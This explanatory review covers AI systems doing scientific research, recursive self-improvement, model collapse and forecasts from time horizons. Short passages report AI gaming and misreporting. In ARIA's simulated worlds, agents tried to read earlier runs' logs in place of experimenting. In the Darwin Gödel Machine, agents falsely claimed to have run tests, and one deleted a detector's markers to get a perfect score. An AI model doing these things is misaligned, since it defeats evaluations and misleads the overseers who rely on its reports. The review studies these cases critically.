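The claim that the finding is new rests on a search of the chemical literature and on four outside chemists who read the preprint. Byrski says only that TEMPO was "underexplored" in this reaction and that this was its first broad test. In June, OpenAI said that the finding had yet to be independently replicated. Other laboratories can try to replicate it because the protocols are public, but Molecule.one had no plan to release the raw data from the 10,080 reactions. Three other proposals from GPT-5.4 were tested in the same period. Two held up in Maria's laboratory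 and one failed.

### A new process after a failed first round

In October 2026 Molecule.one began a similar project with Google DeepMind, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Its goal was a new reaction rather than a better yield. The researchers suggested looking for a valuable reagent that would make new chemistry possible, and asked for a "one-pot" process, in which every step happens in the same container.

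Within three days the system had devised a detailed plan to link two common molecular building blocks by cutting a single nitrogen atom out of a larger molecule, so that carbon bonds directly to carbon. Chemists call such precise changes skeletal editing. Many drugs contain the kind of structure this would produce.

IT之家, which gives the fullest account, reports that Maria took 30 minutes on 12 October to plan 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. The reactions gave some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen atom stayed where it was. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI system had foreseen.

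One of the 384 experiments did not use the incompatible pair, and it worked. Nearly all the others shared one flaw, so the researchers learned much less from them than their number suggests, just as the researcher with the antibiotic learned very little from a random dose far from the threshold. Testing the main ingredients in a small trial first might have saved most of the round.

The chemists checked the successful reaction with experiments of their own, then asked the system to replace the problematic ingredient and vary the other conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran the complete one-pot process seven times and got the intended change six times. Seven runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to nearly 100%.

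By 1 November the team had shown that the process works with a wide range of starting compounds. Inc. Russia reports that it yielded 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that its reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. The missing matches are better evidence of novelty than of usefulness, because a compound can be absent from a catalogue when nobody has wanted it. The researchers found that the AI system had misread some of the papers it cited. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* notes that the two teams themselves described the work as done "near-autonomously".

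People made the following decisions, or did the following work, in the two projects:

| Stage | GPT-5.4 and Maria | Gemini 4 Argon and Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose the reaction to improve, wrote the prompts and set the criteria for ranking ideas | Asked for a valuable reagent, a new reaction and a one-pot process |
| Idea | Reviewed a shortlist after each of three phases, told the model to keep the same ingredients but try other conditions, and picked four proposals | Gave light guidance |
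| Plan | Ruled out one solvent, made smaller corrections and approved the experiments | Adjusted the plan for the 384 experiments |
| Execution | Prepared reagents and supplies | None reported |
| Diagnosis | None reported, since GPT-5.4 analysed the data and proposed the second round | Analysed the products, found the incompatibility and asked for a replacement |
| Confirmation | Repeated 14 reactions by hand, wrote the paper and sent it to outside chemists | Ran some of the confirming experiments |

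Both projects, like Robin, fall between levels 2 and 3 on the scale of autonomy from the first section, but they relied on different kinds of human help. The chemists in the GPT-5.4 project mostly steered and selected, while those in the Gemini project had to work out why the experiments had failed, which is a more central part of research. Without their diagnosis, the project would have produced 384 experiments and one unexplained success.

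The GPT-5.4 project took three months, but most of that time was not spent running reactions. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week, so it could have run the project's 10,080 reactions in about six days.

### An open-ended search in optics

People made fewer of the decisions in a laboratory at Zhejiang University in China. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qiushi Discovery Engine, a group of language-model agents that control a laser experiment. A device with more than two million pixels shapes the laser beam, a diffuser scrambles it, and a camera records the resulting pattern. The diffuser's effect on the light is hard to predict, so the agents have to measure it.

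The first task was to reproduce a 2010 experiment that had focused light through a scattering material. The agents had only the published paper and a description of their own, rather different equipment. In about six hours they took 1,025 measurements, worked out how the diffuser transforms 256 input patterns and used the result to focus the beam. When the other agents considered claiming that the method could also reconstruct images, an agent assigned to criticise the work objected, and a further experiment confirmed the objection.

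The agents then tested a recent theory about coherence, which is roughly how orderly a light wave is. If someone reshapes a beam in every possible way before sending it through a material, the transmitted power varies over some range. For certain pairs of beams, the theory predicts that the range for the less coherent beam lies inside the range for the more coherent one. The agents measured how the diffuser transmits light, calculated the ranges from that and found them nested as predicted. Yang and colleagues call this, to their knowledge, the first experimental validation of the prediction. The agents deserve credit for turning an abstract theory into a procedure. However, algebra guarantees that ranges calculated this way will be nested whatever the measurements are, so the procedure could hardly have proved the theory wrong.

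For the last study, the researchers supplied only a theme, optical computing for artificial intelligence. The agents worked for about 21 hours, made 1,242 tool calls and developed four directions. The one that led to the main result starts from the fact that a camera records the intensity of light, which is the square of the wave's size. If two light waves a and b arrive together, the camera records

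|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 Re(āb)

where ā is the complex conjugate of a. The first two terms depend on one wave each, and the last depends on both. The agents shifted one wave through four phases, compared the images and so isolated the part that depends on both inputs. Language models perform a similar multiplication in a step called attention, which calculates how strongly each token should affect another. Optical hardware might therefore be able to do part of that calculation quickly and with little energy.

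In one test, the agents used the measured term to solve XOR, which means telling whether exactly one of two inputs is "on". No weighted sum of the separate inputs can do this. In another, they used it to distinguish pairs among eight words and their categories. Both tests are tiny compared with what a language model does.

Yang and colleagues believe this is the first time an AI system has proposed and experimentally confirmed a previously unreported physical mechanism. That description is generous, because the term that depends on both waves is ordinary interference, which physicists have long measured with four phase shifts. The part that may be new is passing two encoded inputs through a diffuser to compute a relation between them. The paper reports no outside check of the novelty claim or the measurements, so the result has less support than the TEMPO result, which chemists repeated by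 hand and outsiders reviewed. It is stronger evidence of autonomy, however, because the agents chose the question, designed the measurements and interpreted the results.

### Invented worlds with unknown laws

When an AI system finds something in a real laboratory, it is hard to rule out that somebody had already recorded it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, avoided this problem by creating simulated worlds with invented laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five of ARIA's worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details secret to keep them out of models' training data.

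ARIA's agents, which it calls Albert, had three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. One agent explored, another proposed hypotheses and experiments to test them, a third chose which to pursue and a fourth ran the experiment. They repeated this until the third agent decided to submit a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds, so GPT-5.5 discovered at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules. Newer models did considerably better than those released about six months earlier.

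ARIA's scoring was lenient because it counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false rules. A model with an even, independent chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 in an average run, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4. A theory with five true rules and twenty false ones would score as well as one with only the five true rules, whereas a real researcher would have to work out which rules were true. Even so, a model that could only repeat what it had read could not have found the rules, because they were invented for the test. The results show that current models can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least in small worlds where they can observe everything.

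In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. It also worries that if AI models help design such worlds, the rules may be of a kind that is easy for models.

In a separate test, ARIA gave the agents 40 simulated ingredients and charged them for each experiment as they looked for the best mixture. It expected that letting them write code or keep notes on strategy would help, but the benefit was small. The agents sometimes wrote useful programs, but in other runs they spent most of their time debugging. Tools helped less here than Python did in the mathematics experiments described in an earlier section, perhaps because the hard part was deciding what to mix next.

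### Can these systems invent new kinds of experiment?

ARIA mentions a long-standing criticism that models cannot come up with categories or hypotheses that go "against the canon". A similar objection applies to laboratory work, since great experiments often involved a new procedure and a system may only be good at choosing among known ones.

This description is mostly fair for the chemistry and yeast systems. The Chalmers robots added compounds to stressed yeast and measured its growth. Maria's robots can run only the reactions that their equipment can handle, and GPT-5.4 dropped some plausible ideas because they would have been awkward to run on that equipment. Even the idea of cutting out a nitrogen atom belongs to a field that chemists had already named and wanted to advance. King thinks nobody has yet worked out how a machine can change the language in which it describes the world and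 invent concepts that its designers did not give it.

But known procedures can produce new information. The researcher who looked for the antibiotic's threshold ran the same test ten times and learned something nobody had known. Maria's chemists and robots used familiar equipment, yet no paper had reported the effect of TEMPO on thousands of combinations. Even if the objection were entirely true, it would limit only the kinds of discovery these systems can make, and they could still discover things beyond their training data.

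It is probably not entirely true. The Qiushi agents had no ready-made protocol for the coherence theory or for comparing pairs of inputs, so they designed the measurements themselves. They used standard parts, but so do most physicists, and people often call a new arrangement of lasers and cameras a new experiment. However, none of the systems described here designed a new instrument or asked for one that its laboratory lacked. People had built and calibrated the powerful apparatus that the agents in Zhejiang used.

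Coley (2026), a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that such tools offer an opportunity to ask better questions as well as get answers faster. Jastrzębski told TechCrunch that if AI systems could run tens of thousands of rounds of research on their own, they might produce a science alien to human thinking. There is little evidence for that so far. His company's project with GPT-5.4 had two rounds and its project with Gemini had three, and in both, people decided which experiments could go ahead or how to change them.

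## Systems that improve themselves and AI research done by AI

The systems in the previous section studied yeast, chemicals and light without changing the language models inside them. A system can also work on AI itself, by training a model on the model's own answers, rewriting the scaffold around it, or doing research that leads to a better model. This is recursive self-improvement when an improvement makes the system better at making further improvements. If that works well, the limits of today's models are a poor guide to what their successors could discover.

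According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, or for a process that needs no people.

### What changes and who confirms the gain

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves and who confirms the improvement. The table is a simplified version of their scheme:

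| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | A model criticises and rewrites its draft | Until the task ends | The model's own judgement, or a tool |
| Parameters | A model trains on answers it wrote | Until further training alters it | The model's own judgement, or an answer key |
| Scaffold | An agent edits its own tools and instructions | Until someone replaces the code | A set of test tasks |
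| Research process | Agents propose and test training methods | Through later models | Experiments and human researchers |

In nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues survey, an automatic signal drives the improvement and people check the results. A system could also rewrite the verifier used to judge whether it has improved. They consider this the most consequential case, because there would then be no fixed standard to measure improvement against. Their survey covers published papers, so it misses most of what AI companies do internally.

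Models have a poor record of improving their answers without outside feedback. An influential study by Huang and colleagues found that models mostly could not correct their own reasoning this way and sometimes made it worse. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes a test of nine models on literary translation, in which revision improved fluency and style but did much less for faithfulness to the original. Almost every new system in the survey therefore checks its drafts against something external, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

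### Training a model on its own answers

A change to the parameters outlasts the task. A typical round of self-training goes as follows:

1. Developers collect problems without answers.
2. The model writes several answers to each problem.
3. The same model, with different instructions, judges each answer. It may do this many times and keep only the answers on which its verdicts mostly agree.
4. A training program pairs an answer the model accepted with one it rejected, and adjusts the parameters to favour the accepted one.
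5. The adjusted model starts the next round.

In RLVR, an outside verifier supplies up to one bit of information for each answer. When a model judges its own answers, only the problems come from outside, so by the data-processing inequality the loop cannot add information about the world. It can still help if the model is a better judge than its first answers suggest. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 80% of its verdicts are right whether the answer is good or bad. It accepts 32% of its answers correctly and 12% by mistake, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right. Training on those should improve it. If its verdicts were random, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right, the same share as before filtering, and it would have nothing to learn from them.

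### The generation–verification gap

A model's generation–verification gap is the difference between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several sources of this gap. In computation, checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, as with Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. With facts, a model may recognise that Paris is the capital of France before it can supply the name. In matters of taste, it may prefer a better writer's prose without being able to match it.

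Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them, and in most models further training closed this gap. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it by harming recall more than recognition. After the researchers replaced a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. If such a model checked answers for its own training, it would approve outdated ones.

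Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea into equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and V its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Lower values are better. The gap is G = S − V, and in the simplest version of the theory it drives all improvement:

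dS/dt = −αG,  dV/dt = −βG

Here t counts rounds of training, and α and β are the rates at which the gap improves the solver and the verifier. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)G. If the solver learns faster than the verifier, the gap shrinks exponentially, and the solver's total improvement is

αG₀ / (α − β)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Suppose S starts at 1.0 and V at 0.7. If the verifier learns nothing, β is zero and the solver's uncertainty falls by exactly 0.3, which brings it level with the verifier. If the verifier learns a third as fast as the solver, the fall is 0.45. In both cases, improvement stops because the solver has caught up with its judge.

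Sun and colleagues fitted curves of this shape to ten rounds of self-training, and the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 30% to 45% correct on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it had trained on the same problems, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Many processes that level off look exponential, so a good fit does not show that the gap is the cause. Low uncertainty also does not mean that answers are correct, since a model that was sure of its false answers would score well on S.

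An outside source can reopen the gap. A small Llama model scored 52.5% on the competition problems when Sun and colleagues replaced some of its selected answers with those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, compared with 49.2% from self-training alone. On easier school problems, where DeepSeek-V3's answers were no better than those the Llama model selected for itself, the Llama model's score fell slightly. Whether they added the outside answers early or late made little difference.

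### Self-checking compared with true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model loses when it checks its own answers instead of having them checked against an answer key. It uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from what the people say. A program can generate as many puzzles as needed, each with a single known answer, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

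Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters trained first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five. The tests had between two and eight:

| Training | Model checks itself | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| First stage only | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Both stages | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Self-checking achieved about 62% of the available gain after both the first and second stages. It also helped with puzzles larger than any in training. On puzzles with six to eight people, it raised the model's score from 10.3% to 20.6%, compared with 28.2% with the answer key.

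Having the answer key helped the model more in the second stage than in the first. When the model checked its own answers in the first stage and used the key in the second, it reached 53.3%, the same as with the key throughout. With the key only in the first stage, it reached 48.0% at best. Perhaps self-checking works well enough while the problems are easy, and the key matters more when they get harder.

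Results also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and got worse at most settings. The 12-billion-parameter model improved from 47.5% to 52.8% by revising its answers after its own criticism. It reached 53.6% with the answer key, but the 0.8-point difference could be chance. Larger models may therefore need less outside help, at least on puzzles with strict rules. Gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematical and scientific questions, where a wrong argument can look convincing. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on a standard mathematics test.

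The figures slightly overstate how well self-checking works, because Qi and colleagues report the best of several settings, which nobody could have identified without the true answers. They also found that self-training raised the chance of success on one attempt but hardly changed the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Most reward training had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier, so self-training seems to make a model more reliable at what it can already do.

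### Model collapse

Repeated self-training can also destroy knowledge. In model collapse, each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, and errors accumulate while variety shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2024. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats model collapse as a separate obstacle to self-improvement that would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

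When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of texts, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case it is missing from the successor and every later generation. Common facts nearly always survive, so the models become more alike and more ordinary.

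Keeping the original data prevents the worst of this. Suppose each generation estimates some average from 100 data points, with an error of variance v, and then generates 100 points around its estimate for the next. The errors add up, so after 100 generations the variance is 100v. Now suppose the developers keep all the earlier data, including the real measurements at the start, and add each new batch to the pile. The hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the pile, so it moves the estimate only a hundredth as far. The variance is then

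v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65v

however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

This avoids collapse but does not replace measurement, since 100 batches of real data would have reduced the variance to v/100. The difference between avoiding collapse and matching real data may help explain a seemingly contradictory result. Zhang and colleagues report that Dohmatob and colleagues found even a tiny proportion of machine-made data was enough to stop larger training sets from improving a model. The error in the example above also stops falling, although it stays bounded.

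Filtering can also help. If a proof checker discards every invalid proof, false theorems cannot build up in the training data, and each verdict adds information the model may have lacked. But a filter can only choose among the outputs it receives, so it cannot bring back an unusual method that the model no longer produces. AlphaEvolve partly guards against this loss by keeping some programs that differ from the best ones.

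### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program called a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. Zhang and colleagues explain that practical systems test their changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. It works in a loop:

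1. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent reads the record of a task it failed, proposes a change to its own code and makes it.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and test suites score its work.
5. If the new agent still functions, it joins the archive.

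The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50% as the agents modified themselves, although their underlying language model stayed the same. For example, the agents gave themselves better file-editing tools and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. They also did better than agents modified by a fixed agent, so part of the gain came from agents becoming better at making changes, which is recursive self-improvement on a small scale.

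The gain may be overstated because the system selected agents on the same benchmark that measured its progress. The fixed model's abilities also limit what any scaffold can achieve, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the process depends on benchmarks that people built. In another test, the developers had the system try to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the detector used to identify these false claims.

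### When one improvement leads to the next

Improving a scaffold is a small part of AI development, which also includes finding better training methods, testing them and training new models. The effect of automating this work depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

Suppose human researchers improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system then contributes r further units. Those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is less than one, the total is

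1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the total approaches 2, and with r = 0.9 it approaches 10. In both cases the feedback adds a good deal but dies away unless people keep adding improvements of their own. With r = 1.1, each round adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

Each round takes time because people or AI systems have to test an idea, train a model with it and put that model to work. If a round takes six months and r is 1.1, the rounds take over three and a half years to double in size. Self-reinforcing growth can therefore look unremarkable at first.

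Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% each round. AI's contributions grow for four rounds and then shrink, and the total levels off at about 20 units. A graph of the total would be S-shaped, and someone who saw only the early part might expect an explosion.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more general version. The quantity that decides the outcome is

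R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above one and fade if it is below. If a/σ is 1.5 but only 60% of the gain survives, R is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Slow review or failed experiments can therefore keep R below one even when AI produces excellent ideas.

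More money or computing power speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model but does not change R, so rapid progress is not evidence that AI is driving its own progress. The length of the cycle also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to return in a new model, its effects can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, whatever the budget. Companies also learn from one another. If two companies each get back 0.6 units from their own improvements and 0.6 from the other's, R is 1.2 for the pair, although neither could sustain growth alone. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, and he did not estimate R for any real company.

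Some writers expect AI to improve faster than exponentially. If an AI system's rate of improvement were proportional to the square of its capability, that capability might double in six months, again in three, then in six weeks, and would reach infinity within a year. Genewein and colleagues consider such growth possible in principle, but expect practical obstacles to slow it into an S-curve long before infinity. They say nobody knows when those obstacles would take effect, since the automation of AI research has only just begun.

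### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure it. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much a rise of one point would return through better research:

1. Over the years they studied, research effort and the efficiency of training methods both roughly tripled each year. They infer that 1% more research effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
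2. Efficiency here means how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. An increase of 1% raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For one point to return a full point, it must therefore raise research productivity by 1/0.065, or about 15%.

They estimate the real figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In the simple model, that is a return of roughly 0.6, which is enough to speed up progress but too little for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also find that the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

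The result depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once every part of development is counted. Using that figure in the same calculation gives about 1.2, which is above the threshold. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Total research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of effort is achieving less and the result would be lower. METR, where Cunningham works, calls the calibration "very loose". The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities to measure than for judging whether the industry is above the threshold.

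Even feedback above the threshold could produce only a spurt of progress. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computation a hundredfold lowers the total from 1 to 0.505, which makes training almost twice as efficient. Further work on the same process can never make training more than twice as efficient. Some parts of the work also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

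Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might become much better at optimising AI and other easily checked tasks without becoming much better at anything else. Some early evidence suggests that the gains may spread more widely. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports preliminary work from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which training a Qwen model on protein-folding questions also improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning. If that result holds up, the scientific problems in the previous sections could be useful training material as well as research goals.

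### Figures from AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish most of the evidence on automated AI research, based on their own measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that engineers were adding about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines of code need not mean more progress, since an engineer may improve a program by deleting some.

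The share of the work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

Staff surveys have a different weakness. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the company's survey for its small sample and framing, among other things, and noted that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 9% estimate above depends on reports of this kind, so it is uncertain for the same reasons.

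OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by its own measurements. The company means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. An OpenAI chart, which Willison reproduced, shows that the daily cost of its median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 by June and around $600 by late August. This suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but spending does not measure research output.

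According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic considers the choice of research direction the remaining bottleneck. Tests can confirm that code works, but often nobody can tell whether a question was worth asking until the research is finished. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of the company's scenarios, in which people still choose the research direction, AI does most of the other work, and an organisation of 100 people could do the work of 100,000.

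### Tests with outside judges

Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist to carry out research projects from idea to finished paper, and *Nature* published its account of the project in March 2026. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference, and one passed the first round of peer review. The Economist reports that almost a third of the human papers failed. If about 70% of human papers pass, about two out of three average ones would be expected to succeed. The result shows that a machine can write a paper that referees accept, but it is weak evidence that the system does research as well as people, and it doesn't show whether the paper led to better AI.

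Improvements to AI itself are easier to measure in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the contest's code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and other costs. METR estimated that people could have gained about 4% for that money, but the models made only small contributions.

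The starting point matters here because people had already found most of the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. In an orchard nobody has touched, the robot may quickly pick a lot of apples from the low branches and then add little. Similarly, a company that uses agents on neglected code could see a large gain in the first month that would tell it little about what to expect in the second month.

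Open-ended research has no objective measure of success such as speed, so experts have to judge its quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both AI systems' research taste (their sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and their execution of those ideas. Execution may be easier to improve, because agents can run their code and measure whether training got faster. They have no comparably reliable way to check whether an experiment answers the question. In the self-training experiments, models gained much less from judging their own work when a poor argument could pass for a good one.

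## What the growth of capabilities predicts about discovery

Even if AI agents add little to open-ended research today, they may soon get much better at it. Many forecasters therefore look at how quickly models have improved and extend the trend. Applied to discovery, this scaling argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models complete ever longer tasks.
2. Research consists of long tasks.
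3. The trend will continue.
4. So models will do research that people cannot.

Most of the evidence that tasks are getting longer comes from METR, which compares models with skilled people on software work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

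1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Programs score the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

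The curve has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish sooner. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third, so trying again would help only with the rest.

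### The latest figures

In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or a doubling time of just under five months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

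The interval is so wide because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate where it starts failing. The tasks in METR's original suite took people at most about 16 hours, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the revised suite. With so few failures, one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours. When METR added an estimate of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

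In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer tasks, though it estimated how long people would need for them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are third-hand, so they are less certain than the earlier ones.

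### One trend with two doubling times

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, after m months it is

H₀ × 2^(m/d)

The original METR paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while more recent estimates are close to four. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Length of task | Doublings | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
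| 128 hours (about three working weeks) | 3 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,048 hours (about a working year) | 7 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 65,536 hours (about 33 working years) | 12 | May 2030 | May 2033 |

The gap grows from nine months to three years. A model would reach a 40-hour work week around October 2026 on the faster trend and in February 2027 on the slower one, so the reported result for Astra fits the faster trend better.

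The forecast date also depends on which horizon is chosen as the target. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automating software engineering from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had listed the choice of target as a huge weakness of the method, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

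Whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on how it is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units. For example, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so a model series that gains 15 points every year makes a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on METR's chart.

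The extrapolation also doesn't establish the scaling argument's conclusion, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and a task that takes someone a year is still one that people can do. Almost no individual could complete a task of 33 working years, but a team might divide it up.

### How quickly hard benchmarks fell

Scores on other tests have risen even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the corrections could explain only part of such a large rise.

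ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model scored 0.5% when it was launched in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup. Astra also scored 99.9% on a setup that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with the March score.

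Forecasts of a slowdown in AI progress have done badly. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. OpenAI announced its much stronger o3 model on 20 December, as TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* recounts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that the gains of the following year came largely without bigger training runs. Sutskever may therefore well have been right about model size, even though the articles were wrong that progress had stalled.

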